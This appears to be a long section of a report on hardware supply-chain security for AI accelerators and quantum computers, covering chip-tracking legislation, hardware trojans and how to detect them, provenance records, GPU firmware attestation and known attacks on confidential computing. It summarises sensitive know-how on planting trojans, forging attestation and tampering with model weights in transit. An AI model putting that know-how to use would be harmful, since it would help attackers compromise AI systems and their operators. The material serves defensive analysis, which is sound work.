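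US law is about to go in the same direction. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview).

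*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bill gained support after press reports in October 2026 that US officials regarded a former executive of a major NVIDIA customer as a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang later admitted an affair with the former executive. The allegations concern smuggling and influence, not altered chips.

On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, notes that Congress still has to pass the act, as it has every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, but not remote disabling.

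The committee's version from March gives the department up to a year and a wide choice of methods, including software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company can move the evidence if it knows when inspectors are coming. But inspections add no code or circuitry to the chip, so they avoid NVIDIA's objection to built-in controls.

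### Espionage against quantum computing

The public cases of spying on quantum computing involve stealing knowledge and buying equipment. PostQuantum's *Securing a Quantum Computer* cites a Chinese hacking operation, disclosed by Dutch intelligence in 2024, that broke into dozens of Western government and industry networks and sought quantum technology, among other things. It also reports that Russian state-backed hackers have probed US quantum laboratories. Its author, Marin Ivezic, runs a quantum security consultancy and so has a stake in the subject. He says his own firm has been a target.

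Procurement fronts are companies that hide the real buyer. In December 2022, US prosecutors charged members of a network around two Moscow companies, Serniya Engineering and Sertal, with illegally obtaining electronics for Russia's military and intelligence services. According to the prosecutors, some of the items could help develop quantum computers as well as nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

These operations move parts and plans out of Western laboratories, rather than putting compromised equipment into them as a supply-chain attack would. But a spy who has stolen the design of a pulse generator knows where to alter it. There appears to be no public report of an implant in a quantum computer or its control electronics. One explanation is Upadhyay's point that attackers have little incentive yet. Few people depend on the results of today's machines, and someone who wants to catch up gains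 more by copying a machine than by sabotaging it.

### What the lack of reports shows

How much comfort the lack of reported trojans in AI accelerators offers depends on how many chips people have examined and how well. If a share q of all chips contains a trojan, an inspection catches it with probability d, and laboratories inspect n chips at random, the chance that they find nothing is

(1 − q × d)ⁿ

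Suppose laboratories had inspected 100 data-centre GPUs and caught half of all trojans. Their chance of finding nothing would be 0.6 per cent if one GPU in ten were infected, and 99.5 per cent if one in 10,000 were. Under these invented figures, the lack of reports would be good evidence against mass tampering but almost no evidence against an attack on a few chosen customers. Laboratories may well have inspected fewer than 100, because a thorough inspection usually destroys the chip and a data-centre GPU costs tens of thousands of dollars.

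The formula also assumes that the laboratories publish what they find. A company might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency might prefer to watch the attacker. Some secrets come out, but the NSA's did only because of a leak.

Firmware takes fewer resources to examine than silicon, and many researchers examine it. They often find flaws and occasionally find implants, such as iLOBleed in HPE's management controllers. The absence of known implants in AI server firmware is therefore stronger evidence that none exist than the same absence in silicon, but only for firmware that outsiders can obtain and read.

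Attackers also have little need for a silicon trojan while easier methods work. Anyone who can log in to an exposed BMC can tamper with a server without a chip factory's help. This is a better reason to think silicon trojans are rare than the fact that nobody has found one, but it will weaken as operators secure their firmware.

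## Inspecting chips and tracing where they came from

A buyer worried about tampering can examine a part or check the records of who made it and who has handled it since. Thorough examination usually requires the chip's design files, which buyers of AI accelerators do not have. Records are easier to check, but they cannot show what a trusted insider added to the chip before signing them.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

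Chip factories test for manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire. A broken wire is always broken, so input patterns that exercise every wire will usually expose it. A trojan may respond only to one combination of 64 signals. If the patterns are random, the chance that N of them include that combination is

1 − (1 − 2^−64)^N ≈ N / 2^64

A tester who applies a billion patterns a second for a year will try 3.2 × 10^16 patterns and have about a 0.17 per cent chance of hitting a particular 64-bit trigger. In a one-minute test, the chance is about 1 in 300 million. To detect the Trojan, the tester must also be watching the output that the payload changes.

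Many chips contain a built-in self-test, which generates test patterns and compresses thousands of outputs into a short signature. With a 32-bit signature, a random set of wrong outputs produces the right signature about once in 4 billion cases. That is good enough for accidental defects, but an attacker who knows the patterns can search for an alteration that gives the right signature. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how this could work on a design based on Intel's random-number generator. They changed only the doping, the impurities that make transistors conduct, so that the numbers became predictable while the self-test still passed. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) addresses this kind of attack.

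### Checking the design

An engineer with the design's source code can use formal verification, which doesn't require guessing the trigger. It treats the circuit as a set of logical equations. The engineer states a rule, such as "this output never reveals the key", and the software either finds a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule or proves that none exists. The most common version, bounded model checking, covers only a fixed number of clock cycles from the start.

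Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *VeriChat*, connected a chatbot to free chip-design tools of this kind. They hid a trojan in a small encryption circuit. When a particular sequence of three bytes arrives, the trojan leaks the secret key through a status-light output, one bit per clock cycle. A user uploaded the design and asked for a security analysis, and the system ran four checks:

1. A syntax check found no errors.
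2. Synthesis, which translates the code into circuit elements, showed seven one-bit memory cells that the encryption circuit did not need.
3. A simulation fed in the trigger, and the key leaked out over eight clock cycles. The circuit had encrypted correctly until then.
4. A formal check found a violation of the rule that the status output must stay off. The language model needed three attempts to write a usable set of rules.

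According to Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors*, the main limit of the demonstration is that the researchers designed, planted and found the trojan themselves. They also made it easy to find by leaving clues that a dishonest supplier would not. One of the surplus memory cells was named "trojan_armed", and the source code spelled out the trigger bytes, so the language model could put them straight into the simulation.

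The trigger was also easy to set off by chance. Three bytes have about 17 million possible values, so a tester applying a billion random bytes a second to the finished chip would set it off about 60 times a second, and would notice if they were watching the status output. The formal result is less convincing than the simulation because the tool reported a violation at step 1, although the trigger takes at least three clock cycles to arrive. The tool may have started from an internal state that the real circuit would not be in.

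The demonstration shows that a language model can run the standard tools in a sensible order and explain the results to someone who doesn't know the tools. The explanations need checking, because an expert in a blind review judged only 87.73 per cent of the system's factual claims correct.

Formal checks find only violations of rules that someone thought to write. A bounded check of 1,000 cycles covers a microsecond on a chip running at a billion cycles a second, but a trojan with a 40-bit counter would wait about 18 minutes before activating. Multipliers, which make up much of an AI accelerator, are among the hardest circuits to check this way.

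The checks also end where the source code does. A factory can add a trojan to a design that passed every one of them.

### Comparing power, timing and radiation

A dormant trojan still needs circuitry to detect its trigger. That circuitry draws a little power, emits a little radiation, and slightly slows the signals on the wires it taps. In 2007 Dakshi Agrawal and colleagues proposed using these effects to check a whole batch of chips. A laboratory measures a few chips, takes them apart to confirm that they contain no trojan, and uses their measurements as a fingerprint to compare the rest against.

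In simulations, the method detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit, and *Two Countermeasures* gives the same range as its usual limit. That sensitivity would be enough for some small chips. But NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors. One ten-thousandth of that is about 34 million, and a trojan with 3,000 transistors would be more than 10,000 times smaller still. Holding a probe over one small area helps because it picks up less signal from the rest of the chip.

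Even untampered GPUs from the same wafer can differ in power consumption by several per cent, while the trojan circuits in *HAMLOCK* added as little as 0.01 per cent. Averaging many measurements reduces instrument noise but not the real differences between chips, so the analyst has to use statistics to separate the trojan's pattern from normal variation.

Comparing chips with one another cannot reveal a trojan if every available chip has the same one. This can happen when a factory adds the trojan circuit to the masks, the templates for printing the chip, because the whole production run then contains it.

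Most electromagnetic methods need a trusted reference chip or labelled examples, according to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), which proposes a statistical method that looks for anomalies in a chip's own emissions instead. *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels* (2026) pursues the same goal for trojans that are always on. These methods don't need a clean chip, but they rely on an assumption about what normal emissions look like, which is harder to justify for a large processor running many kinds of work at once.

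Building a detector into the chip does not solve the problem either, because the factory that adds the trojan also makes the detector and can disable it.

### Imaging the silicon

The most direct way to inspect a chip is to photograph it and compare the images with the design files. A laboratory grinds the chip down from the back and photographs it with a scanning electron microscope. Small metal contacts called vias appear in the images as bright spots. Designers build chips from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation, and software checks whether the pattern of spots in each cell matches the cell that the design file puts there.

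In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues tried this on four real chips. They altered the design files rather than the silicon, so that each chip differed from its file as a tampered chip would. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the pictures with a new method that averages many copies of each cell to remove noise. The table gives the results for the six cells swapped in each design. The process is the manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean smaller features.

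| Process | Puschner and colleagues: found | False alarms | Dorschel and colleagues: found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Someone has to review every false alarm. The 65 nm images contained bright blemishes that the new method mistook for vias, so Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together. Finding the vias in the 28 nm images took about 20 hours on a laptop, and people then spent two to four hours reviewing the results. Preparing and imaging the chip requires far more resources than this analysis.

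The method may still miss some swaps despite its perfect score, because the trial did not use the hardest ones. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different jobs but have the same pattern of vias. There were five such pairs in the 28 nm library and one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries. The 65 nm library had no identical pairs, but its ten most similar pairs all scored at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 means identical. The cells in each identical pair do opposite jobs. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same.

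The researchers tested what an attacker could do with look-alike cells by swapping three cells in a 65 nm version of a small open-source processor design and two in a 28 nm version. The processor then treated every program as having the highest level of access. The swaps needed no new wiring, but the researchers did not manufacture the altered designs. The trojan had no trigger, so a tester would catch it by checking whether the processor stops a program from reading protected memory. A version with a trigger would need more swaps.

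The defence adds little area or power if designers adopt it early. Excluding the nine cell types involved from the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013 per cent and its power consumption by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert those cells, but none of the cells left in the design would look like them.

Imaging has several other limits:

- It destroys the chip, so a laboratory can inspect only a sample and will probably miss tampering with a few chips. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but at this level of detail it needs a particle accelerator.
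- Pictures of the vias do not show changes to the doping, such as Becker and colleagues' trojan. Microscope techniques that reveal doping exist, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and hard to apply evenly across a whole chip.
- The published trials stop at 28 nm. Leading accelerators use much finer processes, and Dorschel and colleagues expect more look-alike cells there.
- The design files have to be trustworthy. If a tampered design tool or a licensed circuit block added the trojan before the files were final, the pictures will match them exactly.

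Only a GPU's designer, or someone with the designer's cooperation, can make this comparison. A customer could photograph several chips and compare them, which would expose tampering if only some of the chips had been altered, but not if all of them had.

### Records of origin

Provenance is the record of where a part was made, by whom, and whose hands it passed through. For a server, a complete record would work like this:

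1. The manufacturer of a security chip, usually a trusted platform module (TPM), gives each chip its own secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A thief can copy a serial number from a label, but cannot easily copy the secret key.
2. The server maker compiles a hardware bill of materials, a list of the parts with their makers, models and serial numbers.
3. The server maker signs the list as part of a platform certificate, which ties it to the TPM on that particular board.
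4. Everyone who takes custody of the server, such as a carrier or an installer, records the handover and checks the seals.
5. On delivery, the buyer verifies the signatures, has the TPM prove that it holds the secret key, reads the list of installed parts from the machine and compares it with the certificate.

If one of the eight GPUs in a server has a different serial number from the one listed on the certificate, a technician may have replaced a faulty card before shipping. In that case, the maker should have issued a delta certificate, a signed record of the change. If there is none, the buyer has reason to ask why the serial numbers differ before connecting the server to anything.

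The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, defines the certificate's format. Version 1.1 of its Platform Certificate Profile requires a class, manufacturer and model for each component on the list, but the serial number is optional. This is a serious gap, because the required fields would still match if someone swapped a GPU for an altered one of the same model.

CISA's *Hardware Bill of Materials Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023) gives suppliers a common set of names and data fields for describing parts. The framework is voluntary, and its uses include legal compliance, security, and judging whether a part might run short.

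NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022) shows how to use commercial products to carry out the whole sequence on laptops and servers, both at delivery and during use. It is a voluntary example that organisations can copy. NIST has also drafted a framework, IR 8536, for linking the records of successive manufacturers so that a buyer can trace a part back through them.

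Federal agencies have firmer obligations. In SP 800-161, last revised in 2022 and updated in 2024, NIST tells them to assess their suppliers, put security requirements into contracts and plan for tampered or counterfeit parts. The underlying catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, includes a provenance control, under which an organisation keeps records of where chosen systems and components came from. The minimum sets of controls that NIST published in 2020 include inspection for tampering and measures against counterfeits, but they omit the provenance control, even for the most sensitive category of ordinary federal systems. None of these documents obliges a private AI company to ask for a platform certificate.

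Even complete records can miss tampering. A platform certificate treats a GPU as one part, so a GPU with a trojan added at the foundry still has genuine documents. An agency that intercepts a crate, as the NSA did, can reseal it without leaving a gap in the custody log. The final comparison also depends on the machine reporting its own parts accurately. Moore found that a baseboard management controller accepts a component's description of itself, so an altered card can report the correct name and serial number. The better defence is to give each card its own secret key, which also lets it sign a report of the firmware it is running.

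Records are most useful against outsiders and careless middlemen. An outsider has to forge a signature or steal a key to slip a counterfeit into a shipment, but an employee of the company that signs the list does not.

### Supply and integrity in quantum computing

Such records are harder to apply to quantum computers. A pulse generator contains digital circuits that could hold a secret key, but a cable or an attenuator does not. Researchers have proposed identifying a quantum processor by its noise pattern, but this would not identify the parts around it. *A First Order Survey of Quantum Supply Dynamics and Threat Landscapes* noted in 2023 that there were known methods for building trustworthy conventional chips from untrusted components, but none for quantum computers.

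Those components cross many borders. The Global Quantum Supply Chain report surveyed 160 companies based in 15 countries. Goldstuck, in *Quantum industry faces cross-border puzzle*, reports that 90 per cent of the companies rely on foreign suppliers and 74 per cent sell abroad. The companies named suppliers in 36 countries, and the median company bought from three of those countries. The survey included no universities and no companies based in China, so it misses a large part of the field.

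Although the parts come from many countries, a few suppliers dominate some essential ones. Huestis and Akhiezer, lawyers at Foley Hoag, write that Bluefors of Finland and Oxford Instruments of Britain have more than 70 per cent of the market for dilution refrigerators by some accounts. The 2023 survey lists Bluefors as a supplier to four of the five superconducting-qubit companies it examined: IBM, Rigetti, Intel and Bleximo. The refrigerators also need helium-3, a scarce gas that comes from the decay of material in nuclear weapons. The supply of lasers is similarly concentrated, and M Squared Lasers, a specialist British supplier, failed in 2025. MIT CTL, the university's logistics research centre, mapped a separate set of 160 companies and found that losing a few highly connected ones would weaken the whole network.

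Most of this concerns security of supply, which means being able to get a part at all, rather than integrity, which means that nobody has altered the part. A helium-3 shortage could stop a laboratory's work for months, and contaminated helium might block a refrigerator, but a gas cannot carry a trojan or make a quantum computer give a chosen wrong answer. The electronics that control the refrigerator are less likely to run short, but they run code and can report false temperatures.

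Tampering can do more damage when a single supplier dominates. If one company's refrigerators cool most of an industry's machines, a tampered software update from that company could reach all of them. Scarcity also weakens acceptance checks, because a laboratory that has waited a year for a refrigerator will be reluctant to return it over a paperwork discrepancy.

Government policy mostly addresses supply or the loss of technology to rivals. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on quantum processors, cryogenic cooling systems, certain amplifiers, related software and complete quantum computers. According to National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here — and So Are Compliance Risks for Government Contractors* (2026), exporters need a licence for almost every destination, including Britain and Canada, unless the country has adopted adequate controls of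 its own. Companies must also report each year on employees from countries such as China and Russia who have access to controlled technology. Many foreign investments in the makers of these items need government review.

These rules govern what leaves the United States and who may learn from it, but they do not require anyone to examine an imported amplifier. The staff reports are meant to track the spread of knowledge, though they come closest to protecting integrity, since a person who can copy a design may also be able to alter it.

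On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14413, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (Federal Register). According to The Quantum Insider's *Trump Administration Executive Order Places Quantum at Center of Federal Technology Strategy* (2026), the order includes a new national strategy, a push to build a powerful quantum computer for research, tighter supply-chain planning and stronger protection against foreign espionage. The law firm Baker McKenzie adds that it covers export controls, foreign investment and research security. Huestis and Akhiezer stress its plans to strengthen domestic suppliers and remove obstacles to manufacturing. Protection against espionage could also uncover people in a position to tamper with hardware, but a dishonest employee could still do so in a domestic factory.

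A month after the order, Brad Blakestad, who directs the National Quantum Coordination Office, described the supply problem as many intertwined chains. SC Media's *White House official highlights quantum supply chain challenges* (2026) reports that he thinks the industry does not yet earn enough to sustain them.

Vidal Bustamante and Burke (2026), in *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, a study for the think tank CNAS, also deal mainly with shortages, costs and dependence on China. They warn, however, that Chinese firms' efforts to reach Western markets may be hard to track if the firms ship through third countries or hide who owns them. A laboratory could then have Chinese parts without knowing it, and its records of origin would be wrong, though that would not mean anyone had tampered with the parts.

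The proposed shared test facilities at NIST and the national laboratories could also help with integrity by independently checking how components perform and how reliable they are. A cable or an attenuator can't work normally during a test and differently afterward, so a laboratory that measured one at its working temperature would probably catch any significant alteration. A refrigerator controller with a hidden trigger could pass performance tests, so the laboratory would also have to examine its firmware.

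## How a device proves which firmware it runs

Altered firmware can pass every performance test, so a machine's owner needs to know exactly which code it loaded. The version number it reports is not enough, because a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) can fake it. In attestation, code that started earlier records each piece of firmware before running it, and a protected circuit signs the record with a secret key. Altered firmware cannot easily control either step.

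A signed record is good evidence of which firmware a device started with, but it provides no evidence about the silicon. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to forge these records.

### Measured boot

Signature checks at start-up make a device refuse firmware that its manufacturer did not sign. Measured boot records a hash of each start-up stage so that someone else can check the hashes later, but it does not block any firmware. Many machines do both.

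The record sits in a register, a small piece of memory inside a protected chip such as a trusted platform module (TPM). Software cannot write a value of its choice to this register. It can only send the hash of the next stage, and the chip then calculates

new value = H(old value, hash of the next stage)

where H is a hash function. Only a restart returns the register to its starting value.

Suppose a machine runs start-up code, then a loader, then the operating system's kernel. Real hashes are at least 32 bytes, so this example uses a toy version in which H is the last two digits of 7 × the register's old value + the new hash. The register starts at 0. Someone changes one byte of the loader, which changes its hash from 40 to 41.

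| Stage | Hash | Register, original code | Hash | Register, altered loader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Loader | 40 | 7 × 12 + 40 = 124, so 24 | 41 | 7 × 12 + 41 = 125, so 25 |
| Kernel | 77 | 7 × 24 + 77 = 245, so 45 | 77 | 7 × 25 + 77 = 252, so 52 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value is 52 instead of 45. The altered loader cannot remove its own hash, because the start-up code recorded it before the loader ran. It could still report a false hash for the kernel, and in the toy version, reporting 70 instead of 77 would bring the register back to 45. With a real hash function, the best known way to find such a number is to guess among at least 2^256 possibilities.

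No earlier code measures the code that records the first stage, so that code has to be the machine's root of trust.

To check a machine remotely, the customer sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The protected chip signs the register's value together with the nonce, so replaying an old report would fail. The machine also sends a log of the individual hashes. The customer recalculates the chain from the log, checks that the result matches the signed value, and can see which stage has changed.

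### Attestation of an NVIDIA GPU, from factory to first use

Attestation of GPUs grew out of confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, so that the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, cannot read it. NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs with the H100. It has left many of the details unpublished, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs the process by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100 and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. The process has six steps:

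1. During manufacture, the maker burns a secret device identity key into fuses in the chip. Each GPU has a different key, and nobody can change it afterwards. Only one security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. When the GPU starts, permanent code checks the signature of the first replaceable firmware. The GPU then mixes its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different key.
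3. A verifier, a program in the customer's protected virtual machine, collects five certificates. The first covers the attestation key and the second the device identity key. The other three belong to the NVIDIA authorities that stand behind them, called the provisioner, the model and the root. The verifier checks the signatures up to the root and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate.
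4. The GPU produces a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and signs it with the attestation key. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and firmware.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for those versions and compares every hash with the allowed ones. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.
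6. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state and send it work.

In step 3, the verifier gets the root certificate from the GPU driver, which an attacker might have altered, so it discards that certificate and uses its own copy.

The H100 also encrypts the data that travels between the virtual machine and the GPU, using 44 separate session keys. Accounts differ on when these keys become available. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases them only after attestation succeeds. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret while the GPU is starting and derive the keys from it, and attestation determines only whether the user declares the GPU ready. The second account is based on observation of an H100. The first is a sentence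 of background in a performance study of the newer B200, so either the process has changed or the study simplifies it. In both cases, a careful customer would keep the model's weights encrypted and hand over the decryption key only after attestation succeeds.

A GPU's report is not sufficient by itself because the driver and the verifier run on the main processor, and an attacker who controls them can misrepresent a genuine report. Intel (2026) therefore recommends checking the main processor and the GPU together. Its service verifies the main processor's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service and returns a combined result for up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, the customer gets no result unless a local verifier checks the GPU's evidence.

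Intel's sample result for two B200s confirms that, for each GPU, the nonce matches, the signature is valid, debugging is off and the measurements agree with the reference values. The certificates for the reference values expire in 2027, but those for the GPUs run until 31 December 9999. A stolen GPU key would therefore stay valid until NVIDIA learned of the theft and revoked the key's certificate.

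### Who the customer has to trust

| Step | Whom or what the customer trusts |
|---|---|
| Burning in the key | The maker and its factory, not to keep a copy |
| Starting the GPU | The permanent code and the circuits that run it |
| Checking certificates | The holders of NVIDIA's root key, and its revocation service |
| Signing the report | The security processor that holds the key |
| Comparing hashes | Everyone who builds, signs and publishes NVIDIA's firmware and reference values |
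| Running the verifier | NVIDIA's cloud service, or software on the customer's side |
| Protecting the virtual machine | Intel or AMD, and their own attestation |

All the rows except the last lead back mainly to NVIDIA and its manufacturers. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes separate services for the reference values, the verification and the revocation checks, but NVIDIA runs all three. Its documentation recommends the cloud verifier in a page titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. That title is reasonable if the customer fears a tampered server, since the comparison takes place elsewhere, but the cloud verifier does not protect against an insider at NVIDIA. Running the verifier locally makes only a limited difference, because Intel's local version still gets the reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

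Attestation is therefore mainly a defence against people who handle the machine after the chip leaves its maker, such as a shipper, an installer, a repair technician or the cloud provider. Several attacks described earlier become much harder, including Eclypsium's, in which a data processing unit (DPU) rewrote a model's weights. Confidential computing blocks such devices from the virtual machine's private memory and encrypts the data they carry to the GPU. If the weights also arrive over the network in encrypted form, a compromised DPU can block them but cannot make useful changes to them. A BMC can still turn off the power, because these systems do not try to guarantee that the machine stays available.

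The H100's protection also has some gaps. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports that confidential mode hides nearly all of the GPU's control registers from the host, but 1,042 of them, or 0.02 per cent, still returned values. NVIDIA has not explained what most registers do. The commands the driver sends to the GPU are encrypted, but the pointers that track their order are not, so a hostile host might repeat or skip a command without being able to read it. The researchers recommend encrypting the pointers too.

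### Standards that work across manufacturers

A server contains devices from many companies, and an operator who needed a separate tool to check the firmware on each one would soon stop checking. Four open specifications and designs cover different parts of this problem.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry body DMTF, defines the messages a device uses to present its certificates, return signed measurements and set up an encrypted session. NVIDIA's driver uses SPDM to agree on a shared secret with the GPU.

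The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), from the Trusted Computing Group, standardises how the keys are derived. Each boot stage receives a secret computed from the previous stage's secret and the hash of its own code, much as measured boot updates its register. This limits the damage if a flaw in one firmware version exposes its key, because the corrected version gets a different one. The attestation key in NVIDIA's GPUs follows the same idea.

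The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has published an architecture for remote attestation that mostly supplies a common vocabulary. The attester (in the example above, the GPU with its virtual machine) produces evidence. The verifier (the services of Intel and NVIDIA) compares that evidence with reference values, and the relying party (the customer who decides whether to release the weights) acts on the result. Because the verifier and the relying party are separate roles, a customer can choose a verifier who did not build the machine, provided that someone else can supply reference values.

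AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open-source circuit design for a root of trust, in 2022. A chip designer can build it into a processor to hold the device's secret, measure its firmware and derive keys by DICE. Anyone can inspect the design, which is not true of the security processors in NVIDIA's GPUs, but a factory could still alter the circuit when making the chip.

Of the four, SPDM and DICE are the easiest to find in current AI hardware. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the DPU whose start-up checks Eclypsium bypassed, issues DICE certificates containing hashes of its hardware configuration, first replaceable code and main firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the certificates follow a draft of the standard and put these hashes in a field officially reserved for something else. An IETF page on NVIDIA's reference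 files for a network device criticizes another departure, that the signing certificate is nested too deeply to be of much use. Neither fault weakens the cryptography, but a verifier written strictly to the standard might reject a genuine device. Caliptra is harder to find because a chip maker can use it without saying so.

The newest systems have to attest a whole rack. NVIDIA describes its Rubin platform as the first with a rack-sized protected environment. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud, although some of their customers' work may not run under it.

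In a rack, the verifier has to establish that dozens of GPUs, processors and switches are all genuine and belong together. Otherwise an attacker could remove one GPU and relay reports from a genuine one in another building. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, listed this substitution among the industry's unsolved problems, along with inconsistent implementations and a lack of standard policies for judging reports. They also described extending attestation beyond confidential computing, including checks that reach a device through a separate management path.

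### What protection costs on Blackwell GPUs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of confidential computing on a server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which are from the Blackwell generation. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, once with the protection on and once with it off. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the overhead looks low, but this design makes it hard to skew the comparison.

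| Workload | Lost speed |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with patched and well-configured software | under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model with unsuitable software or settings | 30–40% |

Protection slows the GPU because data going in and out must be encrypted, but the arithmetic inside runs as fast as before. Sending the GPU one job takes 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test that imitated a language model writing text, each step consisted of 181 jobs. When the processor sent them one by one, protection lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software bundled the whole step into a single prepared job, protection lengthened it from 2,500 to 2,589. At about 12 extra microseconds each, the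 job submissions explain roughly 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds added in the first case. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 as a minimum.

The second overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and bundling cannot remove it. Training slows down most because it needs a lot of this traffic. There are two smaller overheads. The driver sets aside about 700 megabytes of each GPU's memory, and data enters a GPU at about 10 gigabytes per second, so filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 takes at least 18 seconds.

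These figures remove one common reason for leaving the protection off when running models. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the time a protected virtual machine takes to start. That overhead arises when a machine starts, not for every answer, so it would matter most to an operator who starts and stops machines often.

### What a genuine report leaves out

A GPU's attestation report contains hashes of firmware and settings, but nothing that describes the circuits. A hardware trojan that swaps weights on their way into the multipliers, like the one Warnecke and colleagues built, would leave every hash unchanged. A trojan in the security processor could even sign a false report with the genuine key. Attestation relies on the silicon being sound, so only inspecting the chip or checking its results could reveal such a trojan.

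Signed firmware with a planted or accidental flaw also passes the check, because the reference values include every version that the manufacturer approved. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns such a flaw in the firmware of the security processor that protects AMD's virtual machines. AMD released the fix for EPYC 9005 server processors in November 2025 and for the embedded version in April 2026. Before the fix, a machine could correctly report that it was running AMD's own firmware and still be vulnerable. A customer can refuse old versions, but only after someone has found the flaw and the manufacturer has published a fixed version.

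The measurements are taken at start-up, so even a fresh report with a fresh nonce does not reveal code that an attacker has since altered in memory. *StackWarp* (2026), from the German cybersecurity research centre CISPA, describes attacks on running AMD virtual machines that changed how a program ran without access to its unencrypted data. The researchers bypassed a password check and ran their own code in the operating system's kernel. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), a web page by ETH Zurich researchers, reports reading and writing memory inside an AMD virtual machine that had passed attestation in full.

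Each report also covers only one device. The GPU's report does not include the BMC, the power supply or the network card, which remain unchecked unless they have their own reports. It also does not include the model. The main processor measures the virtual machine's software image when the virtual machine starts. A customer can therefore put the maths library and the expected hash of the weights in that image, and have the software compare the weights with the hash after loading them. Without this check, someone could run a poisoned model on a GPU that passes attestation.

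Finally, a valid report may come from the wrong machine. Customers usually combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, to ensure that their connection ends in the machine they checked. SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* covers research showing that an attacker can redirect such a connection, so that the customer verifies a genuine server but encrypts the data for a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected products in use, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

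### Attacks with a device on the memory bus

Protected virtual machines keep their data encrypted in ordinary memory modules, which are separate from the processor. Anyone who can open the server can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket. The interposer can observe the encrypted data or interfere with it.

Older estimates put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts. Their attack, disclosed in October 2025, works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. It exploits the method Intel and AMD use to encrypt large amounts of memory quickly, which turns the same data in the same place into the same scrambled text every time. An observer can therefore recognise repetitions and gradually work out secrets.

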